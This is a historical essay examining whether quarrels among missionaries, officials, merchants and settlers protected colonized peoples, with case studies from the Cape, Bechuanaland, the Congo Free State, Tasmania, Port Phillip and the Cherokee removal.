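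Buxton turned next to the rest of the empire. In 1835 he persuaded the House of Commons to appoint a Select Committee on Aborigines, which he chaired, to investigate how British settlement affected native peoples. It heard from missionaries, officers and officials, and spent much of its time on the Cape, where D'Urban had just annexed Xhosa land. In December 1835 Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary and himself an evangelical, wrote to D'Urban that the Xhosa had good reason to go to war and should get the territory back.

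Missionary evidence helped Glenelg make that decision, but it also suited a government that did not want to pay for garrisons on a longer frontier. Earlier governors had fought expensive wars and pushed the border forward, which suggests that cost alone would not have been enough to bring the decision about. But there is no example from the Cape in these years of Parliament giving up land that it wanted to keep, so the evidence cannot separate the two motives.

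Philip brought two African witnesses to London in 1836. Dyani Tshatshu, known to the British as Jan Tzatzoe, was a minor Xhosa chief who had spent part of his youth at a mission. Andries Stoffels was a Khoikhoi man from Kat River. They told the committee how their peoples had lost their land and spoke at public meetings alongside missionaries. Their testimony came months after Glenelg's letter, so it did not cause the return of the territory, but it let members of Parliament question Africans directly.

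Missionaries had chosen and accompanied the witnesses, so it is hard to know how far the witnesses could depart from the missionaries' case. Lester and Dussart find this problem throughout the history of humanitarian campaigns. Missionaries had to write about the people they worked with in a way that would win support in Britain, and most of the surviving records come from that correspondence. Historians know far more about Philip's aims in working with Tshatshu than about Tshatshu's.

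The committee's final report in 1837 recommended leaving the protection of native peoples to the British government and its governors, because colonial legislatures represented the settlers whose conduct was in question. Buxton and his allies founded the Aborigines' Protection Society the same year to continue the work. The society was small, with about 1,140 subscribers named in its surviving lists between 1840 and 1873, and more than half gave money for only one or two years.

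The Xhosa kept the returned land for eleven years. War broke out again in 1846, and in December 1847 Harry Smith, by then governor, annexed the territory between the Keiskamma and the Kei a second time. Ordinance 50 had a longer influence. A law covering workers of every race replaced it in 1842, and the Cape's own parliament passed a much harsher law on servants only in 1856, after Britain had given the colonists a large share in their own government. For nearly thirty years, therefore, a farmer could not legally keep Khoikhoi workers by withholding a pass or a child.

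### Three chiefs in Britain

In 1895 the British government was preparing to hand over the Bechuanaland Protectorate, now Botswana, to Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, a private company chartered to govern territory. Britain had declared the protectorate in 1885, partly to keep Boer settlers and Germany from blocking the route north. Rhodes was offering to take over the cost of administering it. He wanted the land for white settlement and for a railway to the company's territory beyond the Limpopo river.

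The chiefs Khama of the Ngwato, Sebele of the Kwena and Bathoen of the Ngwaketse had particular reason to object. All three had long dealings with the London Missionary Society. They also knew how the company had treated their neighbours the Ndebele, whose kingdom it conquered in 1893 with some help from Khama's own soldiers. The company promised its volunteers 6,000-acre farms, took most of the cattle from the Ndebele and offered them two dry reserves. The harshest group would probably have done much the same in Bechuanaland.

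Petitions to the government had not worked, so the chiefs sailed to England with W. C. Willoughby, a missionary who acted as their guide and interpreter. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, saw them in September 1895. He told them that the transfer would go ahead and that they should discuss terms with the company, and then he left for a holiday.

The chiefs spent the next two months travelling around Britain. Missionary supporters arranged meetings in chapels and town halls in dozens of towns, where the chiefs warned that the company would take their land and sell drink to their people. Khama had banned alcohol in his country, which made him a hero to the temperance movement. Many who came to hear him belonged to Nonconformist churches, the Protestant churches outside the Church of England, and they wrote to the Colonial Office in large numbers. Chamberlain's government had just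 won an election, and he did not want to quarrel with these voters for the sake of Rhodes's shareholders.

He met the chiefs again in November and gave them most of what they asked for. Each would keep a large reserve under the Queen's protection and continue to rule his people, and the government would keep liquor out. In return, the chiefs accepted a hut tax and gave up a strip of land in the east for the railway. The company would still get the strip and the parts of the protectorate outside the reserves. Rhodes was furious that he had lost to three African chiefs.

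The missionaries found the chiefs an audience, but the chiefs had decided to make the journey and did the persuading themselves. The division they found was also easy to exploit, because the missionary society did not want company rule over its converts, and Chamberlain could please the public by siding against a company that had no votes to offer him. Defending Africans did not go against his own interests, and he remained willing to help Rhodes elsewhere.

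The tour secured three reserves, but Rhodes's own recklessness did more to protect Bechuanaland. At the end of December his associate Leander Starr Jameson used the new strip as a base to invade the Transvaal, a Boer republic, with several hundred of the company's men. The raid failed within days and disgraced the company. The British government took back control of the strip and dropped the transfer of the remaining territory, including the lands of chiefs who had not gone to London. The company did keep some blocks of land near the railway.

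These gains lasted, although people in the protectorate paid taxes to Britain and many men went to work in South African mines. Bechuanaland never became a settler colony like Rhodesia, where the company governed until 1923 and settlers took about half the land. Later chiefs used the memory of the 1895 promise to resist annexation by South Africa. Khama's grandson Seretse became the first president of an independent Botswana in 1966.

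### The Congo and the Liverpool merchants

Traders played a much larger part in the campaign against King Leopold II of Belgium. In 1885 the European powers and the United States had recognized him as the personal ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory about 75 times the size of Belgium. The treaty signed in Berlin that year required free trade in the Congo basin and obliged the powers to look after the welfare of its people. From 1891, Leopold claimed all land outside villages and cultivated fields as state property, together with the ivory and wild rubber there. He kept part of the land for himself and granted much of the rest to companies in which his state held shares.

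The claim left the Congolese with nothing to sell, since the rubber they collected in the forest already belonged to the state or a company. They could not refuse a low price and go to another buyer. Officials and company agents set rubber quotas as a tax and used armed men to collect it. Soldiers held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough, burned villages that resisted, and sometimes cut off hands to prove to their officers that they had not wasted their cartridges.

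Protestant missionaries were the first outsiders to report much of this. The Swedish missionary E. V. Sjöblom described killings and mutilations to audiences in London in 1897. In 1899 William Sheppard, an African American Presbyterian, counted 81 severed hands that a raiding party was drying over a fire. But the missions needed Leopold's permission to open stations, and several of their leaders in Europe preferred to complain privately. They became bolder after the state repeatedly refused British missionaries new sites and seemed to favour Belgian Catholics.

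E. D. Morel found the same system in shipping records. He was a clerk with Elder Dempster, the Liverpool line that carried the Free State's cargo, and in the late 1890s he often worked at the docks in Antwerp. Ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back with cargo worth far less, much of it guns and ammunition. Morel concluded that nobody was buying the rubber from the people who gathered it, so they must have been forced to work. He left the company in 1901 and became a full-time journalist.

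Liverpool merchants had their own complaint about the concessions. Leopold's system shut independent traders out of most of the Free State, and from 1899 France copied it in the neighbouring French Congo. John Holt's firm had traded there for years, buying rubber from Africans in exchange for manufactured goods. The new concession companies claimed to own that rubber, seized goods from British firms and sued the firms. Holt gave Morel money and introductions, and British chambers of commerce demanded that the government enforce the Berlin treaty.

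Holt wanted his trade back, but he could have it only if Africans had the right to gather rubber and sell it to whoever paid best. Morel built his case on this point. Where Africans owned what they collected, as in much of British West Africa, a merchant had to offer them something for it, whereas a state that owned everything had to use force. Giving Africans that right in law would therefore serve the merchants and end the main reason for the violence. Settlers at the Cape could gain by taking Xhosa land, but a rubber merchant in the Congo lost both suppliers and customers when soldiers drove people from their villages.

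Not every Liverpool trader took this view. Sir Alfred Jones, the head of Elder Dempster, held the shipping contract with Leopold and was the Free State's consul in Liverpool. He defended the king and tried to quiet Morel. Holt and Jones worked in the same city and knew the same facts, but a merchant's position depended on whether the concessions were making him money.

The campaign had votes in Parliament and could invoke a treaty. In May 1903 the House of Commons asked the government to consult the other powers about the Congo. The Foreign Office sent its consul, Roger Casement, into the interior. He hired a mission steamer to avoid relying on the state for transport, questioned missionaries and Congolese refugees, and compared the towns with what he had seen there in the 1880s. Lukolela had shrunk from about 5,000 people in 1887 to fewer than 600. Casement listed sleeping sickness among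 the causes, along with the demands for food and labour.

The government published his report in February 1904, after removing the names of witnesses and accused men. Morel founded the Congo Reform Association the next month with Casement's encouragement. Missionaries gave it the evidence that moved the public most, including photographs of mutilated people by Alice Harris, who lectured across Britain with her husband John. Leopold hired writers and lobbyists to reply. Under pressure from Britain, he also appointed a commission of inquiry, which he expected to clear him.

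The commission let Congolese people testify, and many did despite the danger. A chief called Lontulu laid 110 twigs in front of the judges, one for each of his people killed over rubber, and named the dead. Others had been resisting for years by fleeing into the forest or across the French border, and some communities had revolted. In 1905 the judges confirmed most of what the missionaries had reported. Leopold could no longer dismiss the accusations as the invention of jealous Liverpool traders, and Belgian politicians began to consider taking the colony from him.

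Belgium annexed the Congo in November 1908. It took on the Free State's debts and promised Leopold 50 million francs in recognition of his work there. Between 1910 and 1912 the new administration opened the territory in stages to private trade, allowed Congolese to sell forest produce and began to replace the rubber tax with taxes paid in money. Britain withheld recognition of the annexation until 1913, which kept some pressure on Belgium. The reform association dissolved the same year.

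The worst of the rubber terror ended in this period, which was a large gain even compared with the other cases. The campaign was only partly responsible, because collectors had already exhausted the wild rubber in many districts and plantations in Asia were making it less profitable. But Leopold had kept the system going despite years of falling population, and he gave up his colony only after the campaign had turned Britain and much of Belgian opinion against him.

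Forced labour continued under Belgian rule in porterage, mining and, later, cotton growing. Opening the Congo to British business did not always help. In 1911 Belgium granted a vast palm-oil concession to the British soap manufacturer William Lever, and his managers soon relied on colonial officials to make people cut the fruit.

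## The case that the quarrels were over who would control the subjects

Most of the people who protected colonial subjects also meant to rule them. Charles V wanted the encomenderos' Indians to pay their tribute to him, and Belgium ended Leopold's rule over the Congo by annexing it. Critics of the case for protection therefore argue that missionaries, officials and settlers all thought Europeans should govern and quarrelled over how, and that whoever won a quarrel imposed their own kind of control.

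### Three kinds of colonialism

In a 1989 article, the anthropologist John Comaroff described three competing models of colonial rule in nineteenth-century South Africa. He drew them largely from the writings of British Protestant missionaries to the Tswana, who lived inland, north of the Cape Colony. Under state colonialism, the British government would keep the peace, collect taxes and regulate labour, usually through chiefs it recognized. Under settler colonialism, which the missionaries associated with the Boers (Dutch-speaking farmers), settlers seized land and made the people on it work for them. Under civilizing colonialism, the missionaries' own programme, the Tswana would live as Christian families in square houses, plough private fields and sell what they grew.

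Comaroff took the disputes between these groups seriously and was partly arguing against the idea of colonialism as a single coherent project. But in all three models, Europeans decided how Africans should live. The missionaries' model was in some ways the most ambitious, since it extended to who did the ploughing in a Tswana family, which did not matter to a tax collector. Lester similarly treats the officials, humanitarians and settlers at the Cape as having three approaches to colonizing the Xhosa.

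In *Of Revelation and Revolution*, Comaroff and Comaroff (1991) describe how Boer settlers moving into Tswana country saw the missionaries as allies of the Tswana. One Boer community made its members swear to have nothing to do with the London Missionary Society. The Boers were partly right. A missionary named Ludorf persuaded some settlers to return springs they had taken from the Rolong, a Tswana people, and David Livingstone supplied guns to the Kwena. But the missionaries could not stop the British government from recognizing the independence of the Boer republics in the early 1850s, which left the Tswana there without British protection.

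The missionaries sometimes disagreed on whom to support. Those at Griquatown backed the Griqua, a people of mixed descent who wanted to dominate the region, while those at Robert Moffat's station in Kuruman backed the Tswana who wanted to stay independent. But the Comaroffs describe both Moffat and his opponent John Philip as committed to "cultural colonialism" and in conflict with African authorities. A chief who welcomed a missionary as a defence against the Boers was therefore also admitting a rival to his own authority.

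### Las Casas and African slavery

Daniel Castro made a similar argument about Las Casas in a 2007 book. He calls the friar's programme ecclesiastical imperialism, meaning that Las Casas wanted priests to do peacefully what the conquerors had done by force. For most of his life Las Casas accepted the king's title to the Americas, which rested on a papal commission to convert the people there. Castro stresses that Las Casas spent far more time lobbying at court than living among Indians. In 1555 Motolinía, a Franciscan who disliked Las Casas, told Charles V that he had once arrived in Tlaxcala with more than two dozen unpaid Indian porters, most of them carrying his papers against the Spaniards.

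Castro's reading fits Las Casas's early plans better than his late ones. In the 1560s Las Casas argued that the king should restore Peru to the heir of the Incas and keep only a distant overlordship. Few defenders of colonial subjects went that far, and the king ignored him.

Las Casas's proposals about Africans count more heavily against the case for protection. In 1516 he sent the regents of Spain a plan for saving the Indians of the Caribbean, in which he suggested that colonists use African slaves in the mines instead. Two years later he proposed that settlers who gave up their Indians should receive licences to import about a dozen slaves each. Spaniards had already been bringing enslaved Africans to Hispaniola for more than a decade, and other colonists were asking for more, so he did not start the trade. But his advice helped justify expanding it. In August 1518 Charles gave one of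 his courtiers a licence to ship 4,000 Africans to the islands, and the courtier sold it to merchants for 25,000 ducats.

Las Casas later wrote that the Indians had gained nothing from this, because the colonists kept them in servitude until there were hardly any left. He also came to regret his advice and concluded that enslaving Africans was as unjust as enslaving Indians. His history of the Indies, which records this regret, was not printed until 1875.

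If the plan had worked as he intended, Africans would have done some of the Indians' forced labour. The Africans would also have been living under Spanish rule, so the plan would have moved the harm from one group of subjects to another, which a historian would call protection only if they counted Indians alone.

### Protection as part of government

The critics can grant that the protectors were sincere. Lester and Dussart accept that many British officials of the early nineteenth century wanted to govern humanely, but argue that governing humanely was part of how Britain colonized. If settlers could decide which Aboriginal people to kill, the government did not really control the colony. By appointing protectors and holding inquiries, officials asserted that only the state could authorize violence. Protection could also spare Britain the cost of frontier wars and let it claim to be better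 than Spain. In 1846 William Gladstone, then colonial secretary, wrote that the Crown should stand between colonists and natives "in all matters".

Private charities took on some of this work. Reid (2026), in *Indigenous Rights, Philanthropy and Humanitarian Governance across the Anglo World, 1837–1951*, compares three of them and argues that they were part of the infrastructure of empire, even though they spoke out against colonial violence. By 1870 one of the three, Buxton's Aborigines' Protection Society, was campaigning for a British protectorate over Fiji. The society told the public that Fiji's trade with the Australian colonies was worth £385,603 and employed hundreds of seamen. Four years later it opposed giving up the protectorate on the Gold Coast, in present-day Ghana, and argued that Africans could pay for their own improvement under British rule.

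Reid's American example is the Indian Rights Association, which reformers founded in Philadelphia in 1882. Between then and 1927 it sent investigators on at least 28 long journeys to Indian reservations, and the federal government used their reports. In 1887 President Grover Cleveland asked the association whether he should move the Cheyenne, Arapaho and several other nations out of western Oklahoma to make room for settlers. It told him that these nations were bitterly opposed and that he should not try, but it recommended getting the Seminole and Creek to open their land instead. Cleveland left the western nations where they were, but his successor, Benjamin Harrison, reversed the decision.

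The association could overestimate what the government would do with its advice. One of its investigators reported in 1894 that a hundred thousand acres of the Navajo reservation could easily be irrigated. Congress voted money for the work almost every year until 1940, by which time the project had irrigated about 700 acres.

The association's support for allotment did much more harm. Under this policy, which Congress adopted in the Dawes Act of 1887, the government divided a reservation into family plots and could open the remaining land to settlers. The reformers hoped that owning a farm would turn Indians into Americans, while settlers wanted the leftover land. A smaller group, the National Indian Defense Association, objected but could not stop it. Native landholdings in the United States fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Because the reformers and the settlers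 both supported allotment, Native Americans had no quarrel between them to exploit on this issue.

The third group, the Australian Association for the Protection of Native Races, began in 1911 and at first tried hard not to offend anyone in office. When police in Western Australia reportedly killed fourteen Aboriginal people in retaliation for the deaths of two settlers, it said it wanted to give the state government a chance to clear its name. It later became more critical. After a police expedition killed dozens of people around Coniston in 1928, a government inquiry called all the killings self-defence, and the association attacked the finding. The minister for home affairs replied that such groups were neglecting the needs of "their own people". The association's committee had included at least five members of Australian legislatures in the 1910s, but by 1930 no government official remained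 on it.

Reid shows clearly that these groups helped governments rule, but he says less about whether the groups left Indigenous people worse off. The Cheyenne and Arapaho had at least a short reprieve, but the Seminole and Creek may have been worse off because Cleveland asked for advice.

### Discipline and disease in the missions

The Jesuit towns in Paraguay kept most Guaraní out of the encomienda, but each town usually had only two priests, who relied on a strict routine to run it. Bells marked the times for prayer and work. Besides farming their own plots, the Guaraní worked on common land for part of the week, and the priests controlled what happened to the harvest. Guaraní officials whipped people who missed Mass or avoided work. Widows and women whose husbands were away often had to live together in a separate house.

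The Jesuits also helped infections spread by gathering several thousand people in one town. The population of the missions fell from about 141,000 in 1732 to 74,000 in 1740. Smallpox and measles caused many of the deaths, but there was also famine, and some people ran away while many of the men were serving in the Crown's militia. Epidemics killed Indians outside the missions too, so the Jesuits were not responsible for all of these losses, but the crowding made them worse.

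The Guaraní could at least compare the missions with the encomienda or a slave raid. In California, where Spanish Franciscans began founding missions in 1769, there were very few settlers to protect Indians from in the early decades. Soldiers who came with the missionaries attacked Indian women, and the friars protested. But the friars also refused to let baptized Indians leave and sent soldiers to bring back those who ran away. They had people flogged, and they locked unmarried women in crowded dormitories at night. The French explorer La Pérouse, who visited the mission near Monterey in 1786, thought it looked like a Caribbean slave plantation.

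Deaths in the California missions regularly exceeded births, so the friars needed new converts to maintain the missions' population. For many of the Indians who lived there, the missionaries were the harshest group. Conditions became even worse after the United States took California in the 1840s. Settlers and militias killed thousands of Indians, and the state's Indian population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 by 1870. Most of the missions had closed in the 1830s, so they did not protect Indians from this violence.

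### Flinders Island

In Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, protection meant removing nearly all the Aboriginal people who had survived a war with British settlers. The settlers and their sheep spread rapidly across the island in the 1820s, and Aboriginal people fought back. The settlers killed many of them, and some settlers openly called for extermination. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent about 2,200 soldiers and civilians across the settled districts in a long line to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula, but the force captured only two.

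Arthur had more success with George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher. Between 1830 and 1834 Robinson travelled around the island with Aboriginal guides and persuaded most of the survivors to come with him. Many of them seem to have believed that the government would look after them and eventually let them go home. Instead it sent them to islands in Bass Strait, and from 1833 to Wybalenna, a settlement on Flinders Island.

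The colony's chief justice, John Pedder, had warned Arthur in 1831 that people imprisoned on an island would pine away. Arthur answered that it would be better for them to die that way, while being treated kindly, than in further fighting. At Wybalenna the government gave them poor housing and often too little food and clean water. Robinson, who took charge in 1835, gave them new names and tried to teach them Christianity, English and the use of money. Respiratory diseases killed most of the roughly 200 people who lived there. In 1847 the government moved the 47 survivors back to the Tasmanian mainland.

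These events played a large part in British debates about colonization in the 1830s, and *Removal, Reform, Protection* examines how Quakers wrote about them. Quakers blamed earlier governments for ignoring the example of William Penn, the Quaker founder of Pennsylvania, whom they remembered for his peaceful dealings with Indians. This let them condemn the war without blaming the "benevolent" Quaker settlers who also lived on Aboriginal land. In 1843 the Quakers published a tract offering "counsel and caution" to emigrants to new colonies, mostly asking them to behave better when they got there.

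### The Port Phillip Protectorate

In 1838 the British government created a protectorate for Port Phillip, the district that later became the colony of Victoria, and put Robinson in charge. He had four assistants: Edward Parker, James Dredge, William Thomas and Charles Sievwright. The first three had been schoolteachers and Sievwright had been an army officer. Each was to travel with the Aboriginal people of a large area, learn their language, defend them against violence and encourage them to settle down and farm. They also had the powers of magistrates.

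Mitchell's *In Good Faith?* describes a journey that Robinson and Dredge made in April 1840 through country that settlers had just begun to occupy. At the Murray River they drank the Queen's health, carved her initials into a gum tree and buried a bottle with a Latin note describing them as friends of mankind. They had come to record what was happening to the people who lived there, but they also marked the land for Britain, as any explorer might have done. Dredge resigned later that year.

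The protectors had little power over settlers. They could investigate a killing, but they had no police force of their own, and colonial courts would not accept evidence from Aboriginal witnesses who could not take a Christian oath. Officials in Sydney and Melbourne controlled the protectors' money and often disagreed with them. In 1842 settlers in Sievwright's district shot several Aboriginal women and a child while they slept. Three men eventually stood trial, and the jury acquitted them. By then the government had suspended Sievwright after complaints about his accounts and his private life, and settlers were delighted.

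From about 1840 the protectors opened stations where Aboriginal people could get food and medical care, usually in return for work. People came and went as they liked, and many left when the food ran out. Mitchell finds that missionaries and protectors in this period often had too little power to control Aboriginal people. Robinson and his assistants could not have run another Wybalenna at Port Phillip even if they had wanted to.

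Settlers kept arriving, and by 1851 Port Phillip had 77,345 of them and nearly seven million head of livestock, according to Mitchell. Many Aboriginal nations in the central part of the district had shrunk from hundreds of people to a few dozen. Disease and the loss of food sources killed many, and settlers killed many more. Killing was heavy both in the west, where Sievwright worked, and in Gippsland in the east, where no protector lived, so having a protector nearby does not seem to have made much difference. In 1849 a committee of the New South Wales legislature, in which large landholders had great influence, judged the protectorate a failure. The government closed it at the end of the year.

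### When control still left people better off

The critics are mostly right that the protectors wanted control, but a ruler can protect people for selfish reasons. A Guaraní family that spent its life under Jesuit discipline could still be better off than one that slave raiders had marched to São Paulo. Villages that won land cases in the General Indian Court could also be better off for the protection they received.

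Reid's evidence gives this reply some support. In 1882 a federal commission used pressure and deception to make the Sioux give up about half of the Great Sioux Reservation. The Indian Rights Association did much to persuade Congress to reject the deal. When the government sent another commission in 1888, the association helped choose its members, but the Sioux refused a new cession. They lost much of this land in 1889, but for several years an organization that wanted to abolish their way of life had helped them keep it.

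Colonized people also put what the protectors gave them to their own uses. Lester and Dussart point out that missions and protectorate stations gave Indigenous families a place to survive, rebuild and criticize the settlers who had taken their land. Elbourne, in *A question of identity*, objects more generally to dividing the colonial world neatly into dominators and dominated. She studies the missions and the Khoisan (the Khoikhoi and their San neighbours) in the eastern Cape, where alliances shifted and beliefs changed on both sides. According to *Christianity and Colonialism in South Africa*, missionaries taught the Tswana a new view of the world but could not give them the world that went with it, and some Tswana protests grew out of that contradiction.

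Even at Wybalenna, people used the promises officials had made. In 1846 eight of the men petitioned Queen Victoria to stop the government from bringing back Henry Jeanneret, a superintendent they hated. They said they were free people who had given up their country by agreement, and that Jeanneret had treated them badly and threatened to shoot them. Jeanneret returned anyway and jailed one of the organizers, Walter Arthur. But the government held an inquiry, dismissed him and closed the settlement the following year, although colonists protested letting the survivors back.

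This was a success for the petitioners, but it does not make Flinders Island a good example of protection. The settlers might well have killed everyone Robinson took away, so removal may have given some people a few more years. But most of those he removed died in the government's care, as Pedder had predicted. The government could have protected them in Tasmania by keeping settlers out of part of it, and chose not to. The reply also fails for Las Casas's slave proposal, which meant enslaving Africans for the Indians' supposed benefit, and for allotment, where the protectors and the settlers wanted the same law.

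Port Phillip is a less clear case. The protectorate saved some people from hunger and perhaps some from violence, but it could not stop settlers from taking nearly all the land. It also did some good after it closed, because William Thomas stayed on as the government's guardian of Aborigines. In 1859 a group of Aboriginal men asked him to help them get land on the Acheron River. The government agreed, but settlers forced them out. In 1863 their leaders chose another site, Coranderrk, which became a successful farm. When officials tried to close it, the residents wrote to newspapers, walked to Melbourne to see ministers and testified at a public inquiry in 1881. They won a permanent reservation in 1884.

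By that time Victoria had a board for the protection of Aborigines with much more power than Robinson ever had. An act of 1869 let the government decide where Aboriginal people lived and worked and who looked after their children. In 1886 parliament passed a law that forced most people of mixed descent under 34 to leave the reserves. This broke up families at Coranderrk and took away many of the farm's workers. The board had supported the law, and settlers had wanted the land for years.

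## What a division needed before it protected anyone

People who think that divisions among colonizers protected subjects tend to cite cases like the New Laws of 1542, when Las Casas was lobbying a king who already feared the encomenderos. Their critics tend to cite cases like Victoria, where the residents of Coranderrk had few allies left in the government by 1886. The two sides disagree about how often a group with a reason to help colonized people also had the power to do it, and how long that power lasted.

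The cases in which colonized people gained something have five features more or less in common:

- The protecting group gained from the subjects' survival or autonomy, for example through tribute, converts, trade or soldiers.
- It held power that the settlers, or whichever group was harshest, could not take away.
- News of abuse reached it.
- Subjects could reach it too, and had something to offer.
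- The harsher group could not capture the government that had the final say.

These conditions come from the cases where protection succeeded, so they will fit those cases. A better test is whether any of the conditions were missing where protection failed.

### Matabeleland

The Ndebele kingdom, in what is now south-western Zimbabwe, bordered Khama's country. The London Missionary Society had worked there since 1859 but had made only a handful of converts. King Lobengula let the missionaries stay, but he commanded the kingdom's young men in regiments, and very few of his subjects dared to convert. Most of the missionaries came to believe they would make no progress until the kingdom was overthrown.

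In 1888 agents of Cecil Rhodes asked Lobengula for the right to dig for minerals, and the missionary Charles Helm interpreted. The agents promised aloud that no more than ten white men would come to work in the country, but left that limit out of the document Lobengula put his mark to. The document gave them all the minerals in his kingdom in return for 1,000 rifles, ammunition and £100 a month.

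Lobengula soon had doubts and sent two envoys to London, where they met Queen Victoria. The colonial secretary sent back a letter advising him not to give too much to the first strangers who asked. Lobengula disowned the concession, but in October 1889 the British government granted Rhodes's company its charter. The company, rather than the Treasury, would pay for ruling the region.

Khama, Sebele and Bathoen did much better in London six years later. Both delegations reached the government, so access alone cannot explain the difference. The chapels supported the three chiefs. Lobengula's envoys had some sympathizers in London, including the Aborigines' Protection Society, but no large group of voters wanted to save a kingdom that had resisted Christianity.

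The company attacked in October 1893, after Ndebele soldiers killed Shona people near one of its settlements. Its machine guns destroyed the best Ndebele regiments within weeks. Missionaries who had lived for years as Lobengula's guests largely supported the war. A few members of Parliament protested, but Britain let the company govern the country it had conquered.

In *Weber through the Back Door*, the sociologist Woodberry (2009) argues that missionaries restrained the colonial abuses that got in the way of conversions. This fits both kingdoms. The missionaries knew what the company was doing in each, but opposed it only in Khama's country, where a takeover threatened a Christian community they had spent decades building. The conquest of Matabeleland was likely to bring them new converts.

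### The Royal Proclamation of 1763

Britain had good reasons to protect Native land in North America but lacked the means. By 1763 it had won France's territory east of the Mississippi in a war that left it with large debts. It also faced a new war with Native nations around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio valley, who had captured eight of its forts.

In October George III issued a proclamation that reserved the land west of the Appalachians for Native peoples. Colonial governors could not grant land there, and settlers already there had to leave. Only the Crown could buy land from a Native nation, and only at a public meeting. British ministers did not want to pay for more frontier wars, and they valued the fur trade, which depended on Native hunters keeping their land.

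The army had a few thousand soldiers to guard a frontier of more than a thousand miles. In 1767 troops drove squatters away from the country south of Fort Pitt, now Pittsburgh, but the families came back. That same year George Washington, who was looking for western land himself, told his agent he considered the proclamation a temporary measure to calm the Indians.

The Crown's officials were not reliable either. In 1768 Sir William Johnson, the Crown's superintendent for the northern nations and a large landowner, bought a vast tract south of the Ohio River from the Iroquois. The Shawnee, who hunted there, had not agreed to the sale. Four years later the army abandoned Fort Pitt to save money.

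The proclamation still had some effect. Speculators could not get secure titles beyond the line, which slowed the surveying and sale of land and gave rich Virginians a grievance against the king. Many Native nations fought for Britain in the war of independence because they expected the colonists to be worse. But the peace treaty of 1783 gave the United States everything east of the Mississippi and did not mention Britain's Native allies. By 1795 American armies had forced those allies to give up most of Ohio.

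The settlers in this case removed the protector altogether. In Canada, which Britain kept, the proclamation remained in force, and courts still cite it in disputes over Indigenous land. Canadian governments also acquired most of the land, but in large areas they had to negotiate treaties first.

### Worcester v. Georgia

The United States also banned private purchases of Native land, in a federal law of 1790, and its treaties guaranteed the Cherokee a territory in the southern Appalachians. Georgia wanted their land for farming and, from the late 1820s, for gold.

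The Cherokee could reach potential allies more easily than almost any other colonized people of the time. They had a written constitution, a newspaper in Cherokee and English, and delegates in Washington. Missionaries from the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, a Protestant society based in Boston, lived among them. The society's secretary, Jeremiah Evarts, wrote essays against removing the Cherokee from their land, and people across the northern states petitioned Congress. In 1830 the House of Representatives nevertheless passed the Indian Removal Act by 102 votes to 97. The act let President Andrew Jackson negotiate treaties to exchange Native land for territory west of the Mississippi.

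Georgia then acted against the missionaries by ordering white men living in Cherokee country to obtain a licence and swear loyalty to the state. Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler refused, and a Georgia court sentenced them to four years of hard labour. They appealed to the Supreme Court. In March 1832 Chief Justice John Marshall ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the Cherokee Nation was a distinct community in which Georgia's laws had no force.

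Georgia ignored the ruling and kept both men in prison. The Court had no troops, and its term ended before it could act further. Jackson supported removal and did nothing to help. By the end of the year South Carolina was threatening to defy federal tariffs, and even politicians who sympathized with the missionaries wanted to keep Georgia out of that dispute. The American Board advised the two men to drop their case, and the governor released them in January 1833.

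In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a removal treaty without the authority of their government. A petition against it carried more than 15,000 names, but the Senate approved it with one vote more than required. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee who remained. According to a common estimate, about 4,000 died in the camps or on the way west.

In a passage quoted by ReligiousLiberty.TV, Woodberry argues that private funding and religious liberty made it harder for officials in British and American colonies to punish missionaries who criticized them. Worcester had both, but Georgia still imprisoned him. The missionaries also needed a president who would enforce the law against the state, and Jackson had little to gain from doing so because Georgia's white men could vote for his party and the Cherokee could not.

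### News from the French Congo

The Cherokee case shows that publicity could fail even where it was plentiful. The French Congo is harder to judge because less of the news got out. Concession companies there used many of the methods of Leopold's Free State. The Aquila Report's *The Surprising Discovery About Those Colonialist, Proselytizing Missionaries* says that Woodberry was struck by the difference in the response. The abuses in the Free State caused the largest international protest since the campaign against slavery, while those in the French colony drew hardly any comment.

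The silence was not quite complete. In 1905 Paris newspapers reported that French officials had killed a prisoner with dynamite, and the government sent Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, who had founded the colony, to investigate. He found that officials were holding women and children hostage to make their families pay taxes in rubber. Brazza died on the way home, and the government kept the report on his mission secret.

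The French government knew, but nobody outside it had both the evidence and the power to make it act. Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and did not want to start another. News from the Free State mattered because it reached people whom Leopold could not silence and whose government was willing to offend him.

### When settlers governed themselves

The Select Committee of 1837 warned Britain not to leave native peoples to colonial legislatures. Over the next few decades Britain left them to those legislatures almost everywhere. By 1856 Canada, New Zealand and most of the Australian colonies had governments that answered to their own parliaments, and the Cape followed in 1872. Settlers demanded this, and British ministers hoped that self-governing colonies would also pay for their own defence. As Woodberry points out, settlers who set up democratic institutions usually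 did it for themselves and resisted sharing power with anyone who was not white.

In New Zealand, the British governor at first kept control of Māori affairs. But he depended on the settlers' parliament for money, and by the mid-1860s its ministers had taken over. An act of 1863 let them confiscate land from tribes they considered to be in rebellion. Māori lost over a million acres, including some owned by people who had not fought the government. The colonial secretary had misgivings about the act but did not veto it, and British troops did much of the fighting.

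British ministers tried harder to keep some control when Western Australia became self-governing in 1890. Under the colony's new constitution, the board responsible for protecting Aboriginal people answered to the British governor, not the local ministers. The colony had to give the board £5,000 a year, or one percent of public revenue once that revenue passed £500,000. Gold discoveries soon raised revenue well above that level, and the colonists resented the expense. The premier, John Forrest, pressed Britain to abolish the board, and Britain agreed in 1897.

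The 1909 campaign against South Africa's draft constitution is a closer comparison with the three chiefs' tour. The Cape, Natal and two former Boer republics had drawn up a constitution for a united country in which only white men could sit in parliament. W. P. Schreiner, a former Cape prime minister, went to London to oppose this clause, as did African and Coloured leaders including John Tengo Jabavu, Walter Rubusana and Abdullah Abdurahman. They had supporters in the press and in the British Parliament, as the chiefs had in 1895, but Parliament left the clause in place. In 1913 South Africa passed a land act that stopped Africans from buying land outside reserves, which made up about 7 percent of the country.

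In 1895 Chamberlain only had to disappoint a company. To help the 1909 delegation, the British government would have had to overrule four settler parliaments, and it badly wanted the loyalty of white South Africans after the recent war with the Boers. Bechuanaland stayed under British rule, outside the new country and its land act.

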